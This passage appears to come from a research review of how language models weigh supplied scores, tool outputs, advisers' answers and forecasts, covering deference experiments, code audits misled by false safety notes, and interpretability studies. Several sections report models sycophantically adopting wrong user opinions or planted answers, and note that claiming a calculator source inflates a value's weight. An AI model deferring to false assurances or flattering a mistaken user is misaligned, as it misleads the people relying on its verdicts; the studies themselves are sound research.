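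Both studies gave the model a record of each predictor's results, which a prompt with a bare score lacks, and neither asked the model to judge a case from the case's own evidence. An experiment on computer code comes closer to that situation. According to Liu and Gao's summary, *Words speak louder than code* (Shahriar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding cues about a function's author, or a note that an automated analysis had marked the function safe or vulnerable. All eight models tested were susceptible, but the cues mainly changed how readily they flagged code, not how well they distinguished vulnerable code from safe code.

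Chaughule and colleagues cite another experiment in which a single misleading signal in the prompt reversed correct answers from several open models. They conclude that tests should measure selective trust as well as resistance.

### Advice that agrees or disagrees

In most tests of deference, the model has to guess how reliable the score is. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) instead states the adviser's accuracy in the prompt.

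Their main experiment used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and 2,000 questions about the latitudes of cities. Each question had two possible answers, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for the latitude of Ban Pa Sak. The researchers measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it gave the two answers, adjusted to match its accuracy.

In a second prompt, the researchers then told the model that another language model had answered the same question and was right in a stated percentage of cases, from 50% to 100%. They had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree or disagree with any answer. They ran each version of the prompt both with the model's first answer visible and with that answer replaced by "xx".

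Because the adviser's accuracy is known, Bayes' rule gives an ideal final confidence, using the earlier odds calculation with a base rate of 50%. Suppose the model is 80% confident in its first answer (odds of 4) and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Dividing 4 by the adviser's odds of 7/3 gives about 1.7, so the model's confidence should fall to 63% and it should keep its answer. If the adviser agrees, the model's confidence should rise to 90%.

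When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it 1.095 times as much, which is close to ideal. In the example, a change 2.58 times the correct size would lower the confidence from 80% to about 37%, and the model would wrongly switch.

The same fault appears in Gemma's choices. An ideal reader switches only when the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. The table compares that threshold with the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time.

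| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the clearest evidence of over-reliance. On a question with two options, an adviser that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so its answer is only an anchor. Gemma still gave up most of the answers in which it had less than 77% confidence, although the prompt included a note that 50% was random chance.

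It is less certain that the model treated disagreement differently from agreement. When the first answer was hidden, the prompt didn't reveal whether the adviser agreed with it. The gap between the two ratios may also come partly from the scale, because a confidence of 90% can fall much further than it can rise.

Suppose an adviser is 80% accurate and a model gives the advice twice the proper weight on the logit scale, whether it supports or opposes the model's answer. If the model starts out 90% confident, opposing advice should lower its confidence to 69% but instead lowers it to 36%, which is 2.6 times the ideal change. Supporting advice should raise it to 97.3% but instead raises it to 99.3%, which is 1.3 times the ideal change. Overweighting all advice equally could therefore produce much of the observed gap, but perhaps not all, because Gemma's ratio for supporting advice was below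 1.3.

The model may have given too much weight even to supporting advice. According to the prompt, the adviser had been trained on exactly the same dataset as the model. If the two tended to make the same mistakes, the adviser's agreement was weaker evidence than the Bayesian benchmark assumes.

When given opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of trials if its first answer was hidden, but in only 39.2% if it was visible. With no advice, seeing its own answer made the model overconfident by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the answer gave it no new information.

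After subtracting this boost, Kumaran and colleagues estimate that opposing advice still moved the model's confidence 2.0 times as far as it should have. The two biases roughly offset each other. When advice opposed the model's first answer, its final confidence in that answer averaged 0.30 below the ideal if the answer was hidden and 0.09 above it if the answer was visible.

In a simpler task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers and 8.8% of its own correct answers, so it wasn't just copying the answer it saw.

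GPT-4o showed the same two biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also switched less when it could see its own answer, but the researchers couldn't read its confidence. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all, so neither bias is universal.

A language model usually sees a fraud detector's score before giving a verdict, which resembles the version with the first answer hidden. The main risk then is that the model gives the score too much weight. If a pipeline instead asks for a verdict first and reveals the score later in the same conversation, the model may keep a wrong answer that it should have corrected after seeing the score.

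### False assurances and false alarms

The advice can also be either that something is safe or that it is dangerous. Liu and Gao studied this with 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pairing a vulnerable function with its repaired version. They ran 16,572 audits using 11 model configurations from four vendors.

The notes came from the static analyser described earlier. A false assurance reported that a missing safety check was present and cited a line that the model could see didn't contain it. For example, one note reported that line 12 checked the value of an index, but line 12 contained only the instruction "return -1;". A false alarm reported that the repaired function still lacked the check that the repair had added.

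Showing two of the models every true note raised their accuracy by 2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Showing them only the true notes about operations the repair affected produced slightly larger gains, but these weren't significant either.

The effect of false notes depended strongly on their direction. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the first four configurations, with true and false notes about the same operations.

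| Model | Vulnerable code, true notes | Vulnerable code, false assurance | Repaired code, true notes | Repaired code, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chat | 75 | 64 | 67 | 79 |
| DeepSeek flash, with reasoning | 87 | 90 | 37 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 97 | 83 | 29 | 32 |
| Qwen Plus | 88 | 87 | 31 | 39 |

False assurances caused two of the four to miss more vulnerabilities, although the drop for V4 Pro is based on 29 functions and isn't statistically significant. False alarms didn't lower accuracy in any of the four, and they raised it significantly for the two smaller DeepSeek configurations.

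Liu and Gao attribute this to what each kind of note prompts a model to do. An alarm about a missing check leads the model to look in a particular place, where it finds the check and clears the function. When given an assurance that the check is already there, the model often repeats the claim and moves on to other parts of the code.

The models' written answers fit this explanation. DeepSeek chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in 28%. Qwen Plus disputed assurances more often than alarms (45% against 36%), and false assurances didn't lower its accuracy in this sample. These percentages come from an automatic search for phrases that reject a note. The search missed about a quarter of the answers that rejected one, so the true rates are probably higher.

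Assurances may simply be harder to refute than alarms, because finding a check is easier than establishing that none exists. To test this, the researchers asked DeepSeek chat to verify each claim separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could detect most false assurances when told to look.

In the same test, the model rejected 45% of the analyser's correct alarms, but only 2% of its correct statements that a check was present. Its tendency to dispute alarms therefore partly reflected a general scepticism towards them rather than good judgement.

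Before testing seven more models, Liu and Gao recorded a prediction that false assurances would move verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms would. The results confirmed this, with a mean asymmetry of +0.16 (95% interval +0.10 to +0.24) and a positive asymmetry in six of the seven models. On average, false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts on vulnerable code by 11 percentage points, while false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts on repaired code by 6 points.

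False assurances lowered detection most for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, two models from 2026, by 19 points each. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 configurations. Kimi K2.6 was the exception to the pattern, because neither kind of false note had much effect on it. It called nearly 80% of functions vulnerable when given true notes.

The size of the effect depends on the sample as well as the model. Qwen Plus lost 1 point to false assurances in the first set of functions but 11 in a later set. DeepSeek chat lost 11 points in the first set and 6 in the later one. When the researchers pooled all the sets they had run each model on, the loss was 8 points for both. Calling a model immune to false assurances after one test is therefore risky.

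### From written claims to numeric scores

If one of these notes is about line 12, the model can check that line and find that the note is wrong. A bare score of 0.90 comes with no specific claim to check, so to reject it the model has to read the whole record and find nothing that justifies the number.

The risk from false assurances is more likely to apply to scores than the models' resistance to false alarms is. A low score can give a model a reason to stop looking, as a note can. But a high score, unlike a false alarm in a note, doesn't direct the model to the fact that would prove it wrong. A score presented with the features behind it is closer to Liu and Gao's notes, since the model can compare those features with the record.

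Models don't always resist false alarms that come as scores. In Chaughule and colleagues' forced conflicts, Llama 8B followed the wrong score 96% of the time, so it must have flagged more than 90% of the innocent cases that came with a high score. The pipeline prompt's instructions probably contributed to this.

In the scam experiment by Jiang and colleagues, falsely high scores also led the model to reject more harmless conversations.

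Several differences could explain why this result points the other way from Liu and Gao's. The scam prompt favoured rejection, whereas Liu and Gao's stated no preference. The risk score also drew on links that the model couldn't verify by reading the message. And the model was very small, so it may have been less able to weigh the message against the score.

Jiang and colleagues also never gave scams the low scores that harmless conversations get. Their results can't show whether false assurances or false alarms influenced that model more, so they don't contradict the finding that false assurances are dangerous.

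### Background text that takes a side

Text in a prompt can influence a model's verdict even if it contains no information about the case. Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, asked eight models to classify tweets as favourable or opposed to a target, such as a politician or a public-health measure. Two of the three datasets also included a neutral label. In some prompts, they added background text about the target from Wikipedia or a web search.

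The background could help a model understand what a tweet refers to, and earlier work had found that it helped smaller classifiers. But an encyclopaedia article about a politician doesn't reveal what a particular person thinks of him. If the model's answer moves towards the article's stance, the article is acting much like an anchor.

Adding the Wikipedia text lowered accuracy in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 12.6 percentage points. Macro F1, which weights each answer category equally, fell in most combinations but rose in some, especially on the dataset of tweets about American politicians.

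The researchers also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the Wikipedia text so that it favoured or opposed the target. Macro F1 fell most, by 27.9 points from 46.3, when Llama 3.2 3B was given text that opposed the target.

Nguyen and Kim tested whether the models were adopting the background text's stance. They first asked four of the models which side each text took, then counted how often each model's verdicts on the tweets matched that side, with and without the text in the prompt. Including the text raised the average match rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. In all 12, verdicts that moved to the text's side were wrong more often than right.

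Direction seems to have mattered here too, since text opposing the target reduced accuracy more than text favouring it in 19 of the 24 combinations. This could happen even if the models found criticism no more persuasive than praise. If a dataset contains few opposed tweets, pushing verdicts towards "opposed" will produce more errors than pushing them the other way.

This finding matters for money-laundering alerts, where the prompt may contain notes on earlier cases as well as a score. A suspicious tone in those notes could push the model towards flagging a transaction even when the notes contain no evidence about it. Score injection wouldn't detect this, because it leaves the notes unchanged.

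Macro F1 still fell in most cases when the researchers asked four of the models to reason step by step and told them to use the background without adopting its stance. The drop was as large as 16.7 points on average for one model and dataset. Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, reduced the losses, but 25 of the 48 fine-tuned models in one set still performed worse with the background text than without it. By contrast, WS-BERT, a much smaller classifier trained for this task, gained or lost at most 1.2 points of accuracy when given the Wikipedia text.

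## Studies of how models combine a proposed answer with their own

How readily a model accepts a supplied number depends partly on how plausible it found that number beforehand. In September 2026, Kawada and Kellis measured this by recording the probability that a model gave to various answers before anyone proposed one, and then how those probabilities changed when a calculator or a user supplied a value. They ran more than ten million trials on 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families, across eight kinds of task ranging from arithmetic to genetics.

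### The law, step by step

Suppose a model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. Before the report arrives, the model gives some probability to every possible answer. Call this distribution q, and call the proposed value v. According to Kawada and Kellis's law, the probability of each answer y after the report is

p(y) ∝ q(y)^(1+a) · exp(φ(y))

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side for each answer must be divided by the total over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent 1 + a, called the prior weight, sets how much the model's earlier preferences count. The term φ, called the tilt, is zero for every answer except v, the proposed answer. The report therefore multiplies the right-hand side for v by exp(φ) and leaves it unchanged for the other answers.

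Suppose the model starts with the invented probabilities below and the calculator's report multiplies the case for 137 by 3.

| Answer | Before the report | After, with a weight of 1 | After, with a weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 (correct) | 70% | 50% | 31% |
| 137 (reported) | 20% | 43% | 55% |
| 117 | 10% | 7% | 14% |

With a weight of 1, multiplying 137's probability of 0.20 by 3 gives 0.60, so 127 stays ahead at 0.70. With a weight of 0.4, each starting probability is raised to the power 0.4, which gives 0.87, 0.53 and 0.40. These are much closer together, so multiplying 0.53 by 3 puts 137 ahead. Both models multiply the calculator's answer by the same factor. The second model makes the mistake because it gives less weight to its own reasons for preferring 127.

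Bayes' rule gives the model's own distribution a weight of 1, as in the earlier equation for combining a score with a judgement, and determines how far a report should tilt that distribution. If the calculator is right 99% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 100 wrong numbers, a report of 137 should multiply the odds of 137 against 127 by 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.01), or 9,900. If half of its errors add ten to the right answer, the factor falls to 198. How far to believe a source therefore depends on which value it reports as well as on how often it is right.

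The factor of 3 in the example is too small for a real calculator. Kawada and Kellis measured factors of about 1,100 or more, which a good calculator could justify. They also found that between 31% and 60% of the tilt fell on the proposed value, and the rest fell on other answers, including the true one. They therefore describe the law as exact for whether the model adopts v, but approximate for the rest of the distribution.

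### The measured weights

The researchers estimated the prior weight by proposing several values for the same problem. Suppose the model initially finds 137 ten times as probable as 138. If it gives its own distribution full weight, its odds that the proposed value is correct will be ten times as high when that value is 137 as when it is 138. With a weight of 0.4, the ratio shrinks to 10^0.4, or about 2.5.

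In the nine models tested on arithmetic, the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65. Across 51 other combinations of model and task, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. All the models discounted their own initial preferences.

A weight below 1 can be justified. An overconfident model should discount its own judgement, just as it should discount an overconfident detector's score. These models had good reason to do so, because on 77% to 96% of the eligible problems, they initially gave their most common wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. A lower weight is also justified if the source is likely to make the same mistakes as the model.

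Neither reason explains how the weight on the model's own preferences changed with the source. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 when a user proposed the value and from 0.00 to 0.44 when a tool did, and it was lower for the tool in all nine models. In Gemma 4 E4B, it was 0.60 after a user's suggestion and zero after a tool's. A calculator may well deserve more credit than a user, but that should change the tilt, since it doesn't make the model's own arithmetic less reliable. A user doing sums is also more likely than a calculator to share the model's typical mistakes.

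The weight the models gave a supplied answer also depended on wording. All nine models adopted a wrong value more often when the user introduced it with "my calculator showed" than with "I believe the answer is", with a median gap of about 18 percentage points. The models cannot confirm that a calculator was used, so anyone who can write to the prompt can give an answer extra weight by claiming it came from one.

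The law also predicts that when a prompt contains two reports and the weight is 0.4, the second report multiplies the effect of everything before it, including the first report, by 0.4. For a Bayesian reader, the order of two independent reports makes no difference. In the arithmetic test, later messages did count for more, and a second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had. However, the size of this reduction differed from the prediction, and the models largely ignored exact repeats, which the simple law does not predict.

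### The model's own mistakes are the most persuasive

A tool does more damage when it makes the same mistakes as the model than when it makes different mistakes equally often. To show this, Kawada and Kellis sampled each model's unaided answers 48 times per problem to find its most common wrong answer. They then proposed that answer to the model and compared the effect with that of proposing other wrong values about as far from the truth.

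Gemma 4 31B adopted its own typical error 65% of the time and other wrong values 6% of the time. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models adopted their own errors 99% of the time and other wrong values 63% to 66% of the time. The gap between the two rates was smallest in Qwen3 4B, at 6 points, because that model adopted nearly every value it was given.

Bayes' rule would produce some of this, since an answer that already seemed likely takes less evidence to establish. But in most of the models, the typical error kept an advantage even after the researchers accounted for its initial probability. Either way, a test that replaces a tool's output with a random wrong number will underestimate the harm from a tool whose errors resemble the model's.

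If the tool and the model both tend to make mistakes when carrying a ten, their agreement on 137 is weak evidence that the answer is correct, like agreement between sources that share data.

### When a wrong answer helps

A wrong proposed answer can raise accuracy on hard problems and lower it on easy ones. In the arithmetic test, the researchers proposed the true answer plus one. On problems that the models almost never solved alone, this raised accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%, probably because it gave them a rough idea of where to look. On easier problems, accuracy fell from 76% to 22%, and on problems that the models always solved alone, it fell from 100% to 41%.

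Kawada and Kellis summarise this by saying that the evidence improves weaker models and harms stronger ones. Their measurements mostly compare hard and easy problems for the same model, so they show more about when a given model should use the evidence than about which models should. The researchers used half of the 48 samples to select the problems and the other half to measure unaided accuracy, which guards against regression to the mean.

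Eight of the nine models each had a single threshold of unaided accuracy above which a near miss lowered their accuracy. The threshold ranged from 16% for Qwen3 4B to 47% for the two largest Qwen3 models. The smallest models therefore lost accuracy even on problems they usually got wrong.

A source's break-even reliability changes in the same way. The earlier fraud-detector example had a single break-even point because it used one average accuracy for the model. When calculated separately for problems of different difficulty, the break-even point ranged from about zero to at least 95% in nearly every model, though it reached only 68% for Qwen3 14B. A source of middling reliability was therefore worth consulting only on hard problems.

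Models still did worse by never consulting a good source than by always consulting it. When the source was right 80% of the time and otherwise reported near misses, never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points compared with consulting it only when it helped, while always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 points for any model.

### Checking an answer and using it

Kawada and Kellis tested whether a model that can recognise a wrong answer also rejects it when solving the problem. In separate prompts, they had each model solve a problem without seeing a proposed answer, judge whether a proposed answer to it was valid, and solve the problem with that answer in view.

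The clearest test used 3-SAT logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists conditions on a set of true-or-false variables, and a condition is met if at least one of its three variables has the required value. Checking a proposed solution only requires going through the list, whereas finding one can take a long search. The researchers gave the models proposed solutions that broke at least one condition. The table shows the results for five of the 12 models when they had room to write out their working in the checking task.

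| Model | Wrong solutions rejected when checking | Rejected solutions adopted when solving |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8% | 95.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 99.5% | 93.0% |

The right-hand figure was between 93% and 100% for all 12 models. Qwen3 32B rejected every wrong solution when it was checking them, but adopted every one when it was solving the puzzles.

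The middle column is weak evidence that the models can check solutions, because this version of the task contained only wrong ones, so a model that called every solution invalid would have scored 100%. Better evidence comes from a version that asked about individual conditions, where 11 models scored between 67% and 100% on a measure that gives valid and invalid cases equal weight. Llama 3.1 8B scored 53%, barely better than guessing.

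The model checked the solution in a different prompt, so it had no record of having rejected it and may never have checked it while solving. The results therefore also don't show a model reaching a verdict and then ignoring it. In some cases, rejecting the proposed solution would rarely have led to a correct one. Ministral 3B, for example, could solve only 2.6% of the puzzles alone. Even so, a developer who tests a model as a checker learns very little about what it will do with the same answer in normal use.

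The gap was narrower in several other tasks. In physics and molecular biology, models adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected, across the 18 combinations of model and task where the checking was informative. The rate was above 80% in 13 of these combinations. A correct rejection measurably reduced adoption in only one of the five families of science problems. Those problems asked for the complementary strand of a DNA sequence, which the model can check against the original letter by letter.

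Gemma 4 31B was an exception. It adopted 93% of the wrong answers proposed in the electrical-circuit and gene-reading problems when it had to answer briefly. When it could write out its working, it adopted 45% in the third of cases with the shortest working and 21% in the third with the longest. Ten of the 12 models wrote a median of 33 tokens or fewer out of the 4,096 allowed for working.

The last digits of the numbers in a sum or product determine the last digit of the result, so a model can partly check a reported answer without doing the full calculation. The result of 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, so a report of 138 fails this check and 137 passes. After the researchers matched values for their initial probability, both Gemma models and Qwen3 14B still favoured values with the right last digit, while the Llama models hardly did.

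### The same gap in other tasks

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) found a similar gap with premises instead of answers. A model that was asked how many settlements the Normans controlled replied that the passage didn't give the number. When it was asked for the total population "given that the Normans controlled 12 settlements of 400 inhabitants", it calculated 4,800, although the passage supported neither the 12 nor the 400. Across four models, the rate of flagging an unsupported premise fell by 8 to 30 points when the models could use the premise to work out an answer.

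Madiraju acknowledges that answering such a question can be legitimate conditional reasoning, since a reader can take "given that" as a request to accept the premise. A risk score comes with no such request unless the prompt instructs the model to rely on it. The finding is still consistent with Liu and Gao's code audits, in which false assurances misled a model that could refute most of them when asked.

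Models resist wrong answers much better when they have decisive evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models complete evidence for a question and a confident hint pointing to a wrong answer. The models adopted the hint in 9.1% of all cases, and in 5.9% of cases where they had answered correctly without it. The second figure is an induced-error rate in the sense used earlier.

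The models differed widely in how often they adopted the hint. On the same 122 questions, Nemotron adopted it 25 times, Qwen3.5 four times, gpt-oss three times and Gemma once. More insistent wording raised Nemotron's count to 51 and left the others at four or fewer. In a smaller set of hand-picked cases, the wrong hint influenced answers when the accompanying excerpt was neutral, but not when the excerpt settled the question.

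These models only had to read the answer in the evidence, whereas the logic puzzles required a search. The near-total adoption of proposed answers in the puzzles is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would adopt a wrong score when it has a readable transaction record. It is more relevant to records that a model could check only with a lot of work.

### What patching shows

Researchers can trace some of this behaviour inside the models. A language model processes its prompt through a stack of layers (Llama 3.1 8B has 32). At each layer, every token has an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's. The model computes its answer from the state at the last position.

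Patching shows where in a model a piece of information affects the answer. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the value a calculator reports. The researcher then copies the state at one layer and position from the first run into the second and measures how much the answer changes. If the answer moves towards that of the first run, the copied state carried information that affects it.

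Kawada and Kellis patched two positions in Llama 3.1 8B on 108 problems: the reported value and the point where the model begins its answer. In the early layers, patching the reported value had the larger effect. That effect then declined while the effect of patching the answer position grew, and the two were equal about 79% of the way through the network. In Qwen3 8B, they were equal at 81%.

The crossover is the midpoint of a gradual transfer. Patching the answer position at any single layer reversed at most 19% of the answers. A second method still supports the overall account. When the researchers stopped later positions from reading the reported value in a band of layers between 62% and 88% of the way through the network, the value's effect fell by 39% to 71% in seven models.

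The number also had to look like an answer to the problem to have much effect. When the prompt attributed the same number to an unrelated problem, Llama gave it as its answer 33% of the time instead of 86%. The number's advantage at the answer position almost disappeared, so most of that 33% were probably answers Llama would have given anyway.

### Promoting one answer or suppressing another

In Llama 3.1 8B, supplying a wrong value mostly increased support for that value and did less to weaken the correct answer. Kawada and Kellis measured how far each answer moved in the model's internal ranking and found that, on a logarithmic scale, the supplied value rose nine times as far as the correct answer fell.

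*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studies reasoning models that agree with a mistaken user. In four models, probes (simple classifiers trained on internal states) identified the decisive steps towards a wrong agreement more easily than those towards a correct answer. The paper suggests that the model has to suppress an answer it knows, and that this effort affects its internal states. The probes show only that the states differ, so suppression remains a hypothesis.

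Both processes may occur, depending on what the prompt contains. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied questions that a model answered correctly until a user stated a wrong opinion. A small set of attention heads carried the opinion, whether the user named an option by its letter or described it in other words. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the original answer. A risk score gives a value, so it resembles the stated opinion more closely than it resembles the "Are you sure?" question.

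When Chen and colleagues disabled the opinion heads in Llama 3.1 8B, most of the mistaken agreement disappeared and accuracy on questions without an opinion hardly changed. In Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion was spread over more heads. The main tests used only wrong opinions, so they can't show whether a model with these heads disabled would still benefit from a correct one.

### A verdict the model holds but doesn't use

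A similar gap between checking and use appears inside the network. Kawada and Kellis trained probes to predict from the model's internal state whether a reported value had the right last digit. The probes were right 84% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 75% in Gemma 4 E4B, against about 47% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

The researchers then pushed the states in the direction that separated right last digits from wrong ones. This raised Gemma's adoption of the reported value from 37% to 53% but had almost no effect on Llama's, even though right and wrong last digits were at least as easy to tell apart from Llama's states.

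A further test on Llama raises doubts about its explanations. The researchers altered the model's internal state so that it stopped adopting the reported value, and asked it whether that value was correct. When they asked before it answered, the model labelled the value correct in 58 of 60 cases, with or without the alteration. When they asked afterwards, it labelled the value correct in 29 cases without the alteration and in none with it. The later judgement had changed to match the answer, so a justification that a model writes after answering may be weak evidence of how it treated the score.

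### Early layers or late ones?

In 2025, Huang and colleagues concluded that anchoring acts in a model's shallow layers. They used patching on Llama 3.1 8B with ten questions from their anchoring test, six higher-or-lower questions and four with an irrelevant number. Restoring the states of anchor-related tokens affected the answer only in layers before the middle of the network.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (June 2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions, each with nine possible answers. It tested each model with and without instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. For one question, the correct answer was 27 days, and the prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine that had stopped on either 15 or 49. A matching control prompt had a string of X's in place of the number.

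The study used circuit localisation, a method for finding a small part of the network that accounts for an effect. The researchers first estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the anchor's effect. They then kept the top-ranked connections at their control-run values and replaced everything else with its values from the anchored run. If the model preferred the correct answer as strongly as in the control run, those connections accounted for the effect.

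Ranking connections worked much better than ranking whole components. On a measure where 1 means even a tiny part of the network is enough, the best method for connections scored 0.92 to 0.97, and the equivalent method for components scored 0.60 to 0.71. About two thirds of the top 5% of connections were the same for low and high anchors, so a model seems to process both largely through the same pathway.

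Instruction tuning changed which connections mattered most. In the untuned Qwen model, the top 5% of its own connections recovered 92% of the effect of low anchors, but the top 5% from the tuned version recovered only 29%. A method for blocking the pathway in one version of a model would therefore need retesting in the next.

In the Llama models, the important connections were concentrated in the earlier layers, which agrees with Huang and colleagues. In the Qwen models, they were in the middle and later layers, so shallow anchoring is not a general property of language models.

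That still doesn't explain the late crossover at 79% in Llama 3.1 8B, where Huang and colleagues found only early effects. Four studies have examined this model, and they measured different things.

| Study | Text supplied | What the study measured | Result in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | An anchor | Effect of states at the anchor's own tokens | Only before the middle layers |
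| *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* | An irrelevant number | Connections that carry the anchor's effect | Mostly earlier layers |
| Chen and colleagues | A user's wrong opinion | Effect of the state at the last token | From about layer 12, with the answer forming from layer 17 |
| Kawada and Kellis | A proposed answer | When the last position outweighs the value's own | About layer 25 |

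These studies seem to conflict mostly because they measure different things. Changing the state at a number's own position makes little difference once later positions have read the number, so studies that make this change find an early effect, while studies that measure when the answer becomes visible find a late one. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) measured the latter for users' opinions and placed the shift in the late layers, where copying states between runs could both create and remove the mistaken agreement. Chen and colleagues found the same late shift, but showed that the opinion had reached the last token several layers earlier in a form that the usual method can't detect.

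Some of the difference may be real. In Kawada and Kellis's experiment, the position of the reported value kept its influence well past the middle of the network, whereas the anchors in the 2025 study had lost theirs by then. A model that might repeat a proposed answer may need to retrieve it in later layers, which it would not need to do with a number from a slot machine. Nobody has run both kinds of prompt through the same model with the same method, and ten questions are too few to show whether the difference is real.

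### Applying the law to a risk score

If the law also held for risk scores, a low prior weight would matter most when the record strongly contradicts the score. Suppose the model puts the probability of fraud at 0.05 after reading the record, the detector's score is 0.90, and the base rate is 50%. With a weight of 1 on the model's own estimate, the combined probability is 0.32 and the model clears the transaction. With a weight of 0.4, it is 0.73 and the model flags it.

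Kawada and Kellis tested sources that proposed an answer, such as 137, which the model could copy. They did not test scores. A score of 0.90 is a degree of belief, which the model has to turn into a verdict. If the prompt includes instructions for doing so, as the money-laundering pipeline's did, the weight the model gives the score would partly reflect those instructions.

The tasks also had short answers and exact solutions, which a fraud case seldom has. The method needs the model's probabilities for specific answers, so it covered only open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Most of the work on internal states used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

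## Forecasts and classifier outputs checked against real outcomes

A crowd's forecast is usually worth following, and once the outcome is known, an experimenter can measure how much a model gained by following it. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores 0.04, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

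We need to score four forecasts to judge how a model used a supplied one: the supplied forecast, the model's unaided forecast, the model's forecast after seeing the supplied one, and a simple average of the first two.

If a model does better when it is given a score, the score was informative, but the model may still have weighed it badly. A poor forecaster improves a great deal by copying a good one, without weighing anything. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), a paper on Italian football, criticises studies that feed bookmakers' odds to a classifier and then praise it for coming close to the bookmakers' accuracy. A classifier that is given the odds and is still less accurate than the bookmakers has lost some of the information in those odds.

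A model that does exactly as well as the number may simply be copying it, as in the 100-case example, where always following the score got 90 cases right out of a possible 98. The average is a harder test than it looks, because of how squared errors behave:

Brier score of the average = mean of the two Brier scores − (mean squared difference between the forecasts) / 4

Suppose the crowd scores 0.10, the model scores 0.14, and their forecasts differ by 30 percentage points on every question. The average of the two forecasts then scores 0.12 − 0.0225 = 0.0975, which is better than either alone. A model that reads the question and the evidence ought to do better than simple averaging, which ignores them.

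### Revising a forecast and averaging it

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 to forecast 31 events from a Metaculus tournament, such as whether Bitcoin would reach $40,000 before 2024. Each model forecast each event three times, before anyone knew the outcome. After each forecast, the researchers told the model the human participants' median forecast and invited it to revise its own. They also told it that a single forecaster rarely beats the crowd, but that crowds are sometimes wrong.

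*AIA Forecaster* (2025) tests a forecasting system built on language models, using 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The developers ran the system with and without the market price, and with and without web search. They blocked the largest prediction-market sites so that it couldn't look the price up.

| Test | Number alone | Model alone | Model shown the number | Simple average |
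|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Schoenegger and colleagues) | Not given | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 (Schoenegger and colleagues) | Not given | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No search (*AIA Forecaster*) | 0.096 | 0.116 | 0.103 | At most 0.106 |
| With search (*AIA Forecaster*) | 0.096 | 0.085 | 0.075 | At most 0.091 |

The limits in the last column follow from the formula, since an average can't score worse than the mean of the two scores.

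GPT-4 and Claude 2 both made more accurate forecasts after seeing the crowd's forecast, but averaging each model's original forecast with the crowd's would have been slightly more accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues found this difference statistically significant for both models. Their test overstates the certainty because it counted 93 runs on only 31 questions as separate observations.

We can't tell from the scores what the models did wrong. Both moved their forecasts further toward the crowd's when they had started further from it (a correlation of about 0.88). That is sensible, but the correlation would be just as high if they always moved a tenth of the way or nine tenths. They may well have moved too little, because each model could see its own first forecast when it revised, and in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, seeing its first answers made Gemma hold on to them. Without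 the crowd's own score, we also can't tell whether the models would have done better still by copying the crowd.

The system in *AIA Forecaster* behaved very differently with and without search. Without search, giving it the market price improved its score from 0.116 to 0.103 (lower is better). The price alone scored 0.096, so the system would have done better by repeating the price. Averaging the price with the system's unaided forecasts would also have done better if the two typically differed by more than about 11 percentage points.

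With search, the system was more accurate than the price before seeing it, and improved further after seeing it, scoring 0.075. A simple average of the system's own forecast and the price would have matched that score only if the two typically differed by about 25 points, which is a lot for two accurate forecasters. This is the best evidence in the table that a model can add information to a supplied number and weigh the two reasonably well.

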